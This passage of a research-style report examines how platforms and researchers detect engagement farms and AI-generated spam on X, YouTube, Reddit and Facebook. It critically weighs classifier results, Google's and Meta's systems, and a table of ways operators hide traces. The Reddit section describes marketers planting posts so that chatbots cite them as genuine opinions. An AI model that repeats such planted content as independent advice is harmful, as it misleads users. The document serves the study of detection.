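| Sale of accounts | Age or followers | Often very little in the posts |

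TeleTwin differs from most commercial farming in other ways. Its ordinary channels covered much of the same news, so they were more alike than randomly chosen Facebook pages would be. A farm's posts might stand out more against a varied background, but a large platform would also have far more ordinary accounts that a detector could flag by mistake. The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, while many farms use old accounts.

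### Farms that still repeat themselves

Many commercial operators don't reword their posts even slightly. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined accounts on X that wrote mostly in Chinese but appeared among posts the platform had classified as Japanese. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they found 734,173 accounts that mainly posted texts repeated by several accounts. These accounts published about 495 million such posts.

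Only 0.038% of the accounts' posts made political claims. About 23% offered ways to make money, including investments, part-time jobs and outright fraud, and much of the rest was meaningless phrases, everyday remarks and good wishes.

Many operators disguised the repetition without rewriting the text. The most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly as posted. The rest matched after simple cleaning, in which the researchers removed emoji, links, account names and spaces and standardized the characters. A detector that compares raw text would have missed almost all of these posts.

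One surge in coordinated posting came five days after X began, on November 8, 2024, to base creator payouts on engagement from its paying users. Words about the payout program were seven times as common in the coordinated accounts' text posts as in those of other Chinese-language accounts. However, activity by those other accounts also rose about sevenfold on the day of the surge, so a change in how X classified posts could explain the jump.

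The median time between an account's first and last post was about 1.8 days. X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts when the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. The suspensions support the researchers' classification, but they don't show that repeated text led to the removals, because X doesn't publish its reasons.

At the text prices given earlier, generating new wording for all 495 million posts would cost roughly $10,000 to $25,000, or one to three cents per account, so cost alone seems unlikely to explain the copying. The operators may earn enough in two days to replace each account, or they may expect X to remove the accounts whatever they post. Ichikawa and colleagues could not detect farms that reword their posts, so their figures don't show what share of farms still copy.

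## Detection from account behavior and platform data

An engagement farm can reword every post for almost nothing, but a detector can use the age, followers and behavior of the accounts without reading the posts. How long this approach keeps working depends on how much a farm would have to pay to make its accounts look ordinary.

### Age, followers and profile details

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared the two kinds of evidence on 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, of which human reviewers had labeled 1,045 as bots. One classifier used 12 content features, such as the length of an account's biography and the number of links and hashtags in a single post. The other used 24 features that Katyal calls behavioral, although many describe the account more than its conduct. The 24 include the account's age, follower and following counts, posts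 per day, profile completeness and the digits in its name.

Both classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Katyal trained them on 70% of the accounts and tested them on the remaining 730. The content classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.842 and the behavioral classifier had one of 0.981. A classifier using all the features scored only slightly higher, at 0.984. At the standard cutoff, the content classifier wrongly flagged 13% of the human accounts and missed 32% of the bots, while the behavioral classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% and missed 11.8%.

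The comparison puts content-based detection at a disadvantage, because the 12 content features are mostly counts that ignore what a post means. The classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on whole messages would be a stronger baseline.

Katyal then ran two tests to imitate an operator using a language model. In the first, a program edited the bots' posts to have about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts, and removed strings of capitals and repeated exclamation marks. The content classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The second test directly replaced the bots' content features with values from human accounts, and the content classifier's ROC-AUC fell to 0.466. The behavioral classifier's ROC-AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests.

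The score of 0.466 is not clearly worse than guessing, although Katyal describes it as well below chance. With 416 human accounts and 314 bots in the test, a detector that only guessed would typically score within about 0.02 of 0.5. A score near 0.5 is also expected, since values drawn from human accounts contain no information about which accounts are bots. The second test therefore shows the worst possible case for these 12 features. It doesn't measure what a language model can do, and Katyal used no language model in either test.

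The behavioral result also follows from the design. Katyal changed only the content, so the behavioral classifier received the same inputs as before and produced the same outputs. This confirms that rewording posts doesn't hide an account's history, but it doesn't show how hard that history is to imitate. Testing that would require changing the behavioral features as well.

Some of these features would be easy to change. Katyal assumes that an operator can freely fill in profile fields, which determine about half of the 24 features, including all those about the account's name. Removing either all the name features or all the profile features lowered the ROC-AUC by only about 0.001, so they hardly matter. But a script that follows accounts and likes posts could also change three of the four most important features, which were the number of accounts an account follows, that number divided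 by the account's age, and its ratio of posts to likes. The typical bot in the data followed about 18 accounts and the typical human about 400 (geometric means, which keep a few very large accounts from dominating). An operator could close that gap, provided the platform didn't notice the burst of following.

Account age, the most important feature, takes time or money to fake. In Katyal's data, bot accounts were 3.9 years old on average and human accounts 6.6. Most of the fox8 bots, however, were more than seven years old, so their age would have made them look human. Katyal acknowledges that buying aged accounts gets around such features.

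The human accounts were also unusual. Twitter had verified 46% of them, compared with about 1% of the bots, at a time when it mainly gave badges to prominent people. The classifier was therefore partly separating bots from celebrities, which is easier than separating bots from new users with few followers. The badge has since become a much weaker signal because X began selling it in late 2022.

### Changes in what an account does

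A person who buys an old account usually uses it differently than its previous owner did. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested whether such changes can expose bots and coordinated accounts.

One method turns each account's history into two strings of characters. The first records actions, with T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. The second records whether each post contained text, a link, a hashtag, a picture or a mention. Neither string records the words, so a language model could reword every post without changing either one.

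The researchers then cut the strings into segments, for example wherever the account had been inactive for more than an hour, and measured how much each segment differed from the one before. One of their measures uses file compression. A compression program saves space by storing repeated patterns only once, so two similar strings take up little more space together than one of them does alone. If C(s) is the compressed size of string s, the distance between two segments is

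(C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))) / max(C(s₁), C(s₂))

Suppose two segments compress to 50 and 60 bytes. If they compress to 65 bytes when joined, the distance is 15/60, or 0.25, so the account is behaving much as it did before. If they compress to 104 bytes when joined, the distance is 0.9, and the account has changed its habits almost completely. Twenty numbers summarize all of an account's distances, and a classifier labels the account based on the accounts with the most similar numbers.

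People's behavior changed moderately from one segment to the next. Some bots hardly changed, as expected of a script, while others changed drastically, perhaps because someone had given them a new purpose. On 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts, the method had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer.

The researchers also tested whether comparing accounts with one another could separate the ChatGPT-written fox8 bots from people, which the original fox8 study had not done. Comparing what the accounts retweeted gave an F1 score of 0.99, as did comparing when they posted. The behavior-change method scored 0.94. Comparing hashtags scored only 0.34 because it found just 21% of the bots. The operators' use of ChatGPT did not hide the network from the two best methods.

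Those two scores may be too high, though. The bots were active in 2022 and 2023, while the human accounts came from four collections whose names date them from 2017 to 2019. Ariyarathne and colleagues note that the two groups posted on noticeably different timelines. If their posts come from different years, comparing retweets or posting times could separate the groups even if the bots hadn't been coordinated.

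Classifying accounts from 32 influence campaigns by changes in their behavior gave an average F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for posting times, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for retweets. The behavior-change score ranged from 0.71 for a campaign from Qatar to 1.00 for one from China and one from Venezuela. But the classifier used the correct labels of a campaign's other accounts to classify each account, and an investigator facing a new farm has no such labels. Patterns of change were also similar within a campaign but differed between campaigns, so a classifier trained on one farm might not work on the next.

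The method seems well suited to detecting hijacked pages. Life Nature's switch from a band's concerts to AI images would have appeared as an abrupt change in any record of its activity. However, an innocent hobbyist who joins a payout program and starts posting ten times a day would also show an abrupt change. The researchers left out bots and people with fewer than 20 posts, so the method could not assess a warehoused account until someone began to use it.

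### Google's search for related channels

A platform can look for common ownership in its own records as well as in public activity. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe a system built at Google to find groups of channels that mass-produce AI-generated spam. They refer to online video platforms in general without mentioning YouTube, which Google owns.

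The system first groups channels that probably have the same operator or use the same script. It checks how accounts use Google's programming interfaces, when they are active and what metadata AI tools have left in their files. The paper mentions shared internet addresses and devices as established ways to link accounts, but does not disclose Google's own list of signals.

A separate part of the system scores what the channels publish. One stage condenses video frames, sound and transcripts into a short written summary. It also uses how often a channel uploads and how soon after its creation it posted its first video, because a script can publish faster than a person. A version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scores the whole channel from the summary. Google adapted the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the entire model, so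 retraining it when spammers adopt a new video generator takes little computation.

The system targets a group of channels only when they appear to share an operator and carry similar AI-generated content. It acts automatically on the highest scores, clears channels that look legitimate and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Grouping also addresses a weakness in YouTube's payout rule on repetition, because a farm that rotates its templates to make each channel look varied would still look repetitive when its channels are assessed together.

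Mathur and colleagues report the following results for the content-scoring component. For approvals, precision is the share of approved cases that were acceptable.

| Type of AI-generated content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violation | 95% | 68% |
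| Sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approval | 72% | 95% |

Google set the cutoffs for violations high to protect legitimate creators. As a result, nearly a third of violations in the sexual category don't trigger automatic action. The weakest result is in child safety, where 28% of the cases the model cleared had broken the rules. The paper gives no results for cases the model automatically labeled as violations in that category. It also omits the number of test cases and the share that were violations, which affects precision.

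The paper reports that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned but doesn't explain who could overturn them. If the figure counts successful appeals, it could miss most wrongful terminations. Suppose five of 100 terminations are mistakes, as a precision of 95% would imply, and only one of the five owners wins an appeal. The overturn rate would be 1%, and four mistakes would stand. A farmer with dozens of channels also has little reason to appeal, which keeps the rate low. However, the requirement that channels belong to a suspicious group may prevent many of the classifier's errors from leading to terminations.

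That requirement doesn't protect everyone, since students of the same engagement-farming course could still look like a single operator. It also means a farm with only one channel is not the system's main target.

Mathur and colleagues say that the system reduced the average time needed to validate a group by 32% and to review content by 50%, compared with human reviewers. They don't say how many groups or channels it terminated, or what share of all such abuse it caught. Without these figures, readers can't tell how much abuse the system missed, even if every termination was correct. Other researchers can't test the method because they lack the linking signals and the data. The paper says that results for the newest video generators, such as Sora, were limited because too few labeled examples existed.

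### Reddit and spam written for chatbots

According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Reddit announced on July 6 that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. These systems check for suspicious signs as soon as someone creates an account and use language models to look for subtle coordination that older tools missed. Reddit also requires accounts that appear automated to prove that a person runs them.

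Some of this spam aims to influence chatbots more than people. ChatGPT and Gemini often draw on Reddit discussions, so marketers plant recommendations there, hoping the chatbots will repeat them as genuine opinions. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026), moderators of a biohacking forum said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been doing this. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects, which also kept ordinary users from posting about them. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a preprint by three Cornell University researchers suggesting that such posts can easily shape the output of AI research tools.

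A marketer of this kind doesn't need many human views, and may not need the post to last, because it has provided much of its commercial value once a chatbot cites it. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get chatbots to mention them, told The Star that ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day of their creation. Reddit later removed some of the same posts, and Ahmed responded by continuing to publish new ones.

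Ahmed also said that some clients had benefited from creating and moderating their own forums. This gives them control over much of the enforcement in those forums, since volunteer moderators made more than 52% of all removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025.

Reddit says users saw 20% less spam, but news reports differ on the baseline. The Star and Social Media Today describe a fall from a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) describes a fall from the previous three months. Reddit says it is catching more spam because its tools have improved, not because spam has meaningfully increased. If so, the fall in the spam users see is real progress. But that spam got past the filters, at least temporarily, and the reports don't explain how Reddit counted the spam it never identified.

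The most quoted number, 23 million spam views a day, is also an estimate. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026) cites a June post in which Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the company blocked up to that number. Blocked views never happen, so Reddit has to estimate how many people would have seen each post. Dividing 23 million views by 25,000 posts and comments gives an average of 920, compared with about 38 per reply for the pro-Trump network on X. Posts on Reddit may reach more people, but Reddit may also have assumed that spam would have spread as well as ordinary posts.

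Reddit also revokes nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Votes decide which posts rise to the top of a forum, so a marketer can use fake ones to make a planted recommendation look popular. Reddit has a reason to choose flattering figures, though. It earns money from advertising and from licensing its discussions to AI companies, and both depend on the belief that real people wrote those discussions.

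Reddit's moderators have less information than its automated systems. In 2025, Reddit began letting users hide their posting history, and moderators reported that bot farms were taking advantage of this, according to PPC Land. A moderator who suspects an account may now see little more than its posts in one forum. Reddit's systems can still use the full history, so the change mainly makes detection harder for moderators, who make about half of the removals.

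### Meta's claim about behavior

Meta claimed in August 2026 that behavioral detection still works against AI-enabled influence operations. It argued that operators who use generated content still need accounts, devices and organization, and can't completely hide the traces these leave.

Some of Meta's cases support this. One Russian network hid its location with proxy servers, which pass a user's traffic through another address. It prepared some of its Facebook Pages months before Hungary's election by filling them with legitimate news, then renamed the dormant Pages simultaneously just before its campaign began. Better-written articles could not have disguised the simultaneous renaming, although Meta doesn't say whether it led investigators to the network.

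An Iranian network that targeted African countries was more careful. It used proxy servers and devices with no history of other fake accounts, so its accounts had fewer technical connections. Meta still found the network, but here also it says little about how. With only 47 accounts and Pages, the network could afford precautions that would be too expensive for most farms. Suppose a phone costs $50 (an invented figure) and each account on it makes the $33 profit of the earlier example. The farmer loses $17 with one account per phone and makes $16 with two, but the two accounts then share a device. Reusing the phone after losing the first account would instead link the new account to one that Meta had already removed.

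Meta found some networks through outside tips rather than account behavior. It started with email addresses from the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center and found more than 2,000 accounts that promoted fake investments and other scams. It uncovered a benefits scam with more than 10,000 accounts and other assets after a partner shared a list of suspicious advertising accounts. Both cases are successes for information sharing, and they suggest that Meta's own monitoring had missed at least part of each network.

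Meta also warns that its advantage will probably not last. It is watching the spread of AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, but has not yet seen malicious operators use them extensively. An agent could run an account for months, following people, liking posts, answering comments and keeping irregular hours. This would change the features in Katyal's classifier and make sudden changes in behavior less likely. The agent's owner would still need internet connections, phone numbers and somewhere to receive money, so agents may weaken the signals that outside researchers use well before they weaken those only platforms can see.

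Outside evidence partly supports Meta's claim. Posting times and retweets exposed the fox8 bots despite their varied wording, but the best detector in the Telegram experiment had trouble with campaigns that posted their message only once a day. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, cites some experiments with detection accuracy above 98% and others in which up to 29.6% of bots enhanced by language models escaped detection. These results come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but neither shows how many bots escape detection on a real platform.

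Xiong and colleagues also argue that operators have an advantage over platforms. An operator can cheaply alter a post many times to learn what gets through, while a platform has to check its decisions and loses users' trust when it punishes the wrong people. This argument applies most clearly to content, because an operator testing combinations of devices and addresses loses an account each time an attempt fails.

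These studies cannot show whether Meta is right, because outside researchers test different detectors from the ones Meta uses. The table shows which traces each side can normally see and how an operator might hide them.

| Trace | Visible to outsiders? | How an operator can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, links and posting times | Usually | Reword posts, move links into comments, add delays |
| Account age and earlier posts | Often, unless the user hides them | Buy or steal an old account |
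| Devices, logins and internet addresses | No | Use separate devices and proxy servers |
| Phone numbers and email addresses | Rarely | Buy new ones |
| Bank or payment accounts | Rarely | Recruit other people to receive the money |

The traces that only platforms can see tend to be expensive to hide, particularly for large farms, which makes Meta's claim plausible. Meta may therefore be able to find networks that researchers can't detect from public posts.

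Outsiders also work with old data. *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media* (Loru, Di Marco and colleagues, 2026) uses the same compression formula as the behavior-change study, but to compare different accounts with one another. The method can link accounts through shared posts, text or timing on any platform and in any language, and it doesn't need a language model. But the six datasets used to test it run from 2007 to January 1, 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release, so even a very good result on them would be little evidence of how well the method detects the farms of 2026.

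Meta shares technical indicators from its influence operation cases so that other investigators can look for the same operators, but the indicators come only from networks Meta found. Judging how well its detection works would require an estimate of how many networks it missed.

One way would be to compare two independent searches. If the platform finds A fake accounts, outside researchers find B, and M accounts appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

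AB/M

Suppose the platform has removed 800 accounts and researchers have separately identified 100. If the platform removed 80 of those 100, the estimated total is 1,000 accounts, and the platform has found about 80% of them. If it removed only 20 of them, the estimate rises to 4,000 and the platform's share falls to 20%.

The formula assumes that each side is as likely to find an account the other has found as one the other has missed. In practice, both find careless farms more easily, which increases the overlap and makes the platform's detection look better than it is. False accusations by the researchers would have the opposite effect, because the platform would have no reason to remove those accounts. The comparison would also require a full list of the accounts the platform removed, but Meta's report gives only totals for its largest networks.
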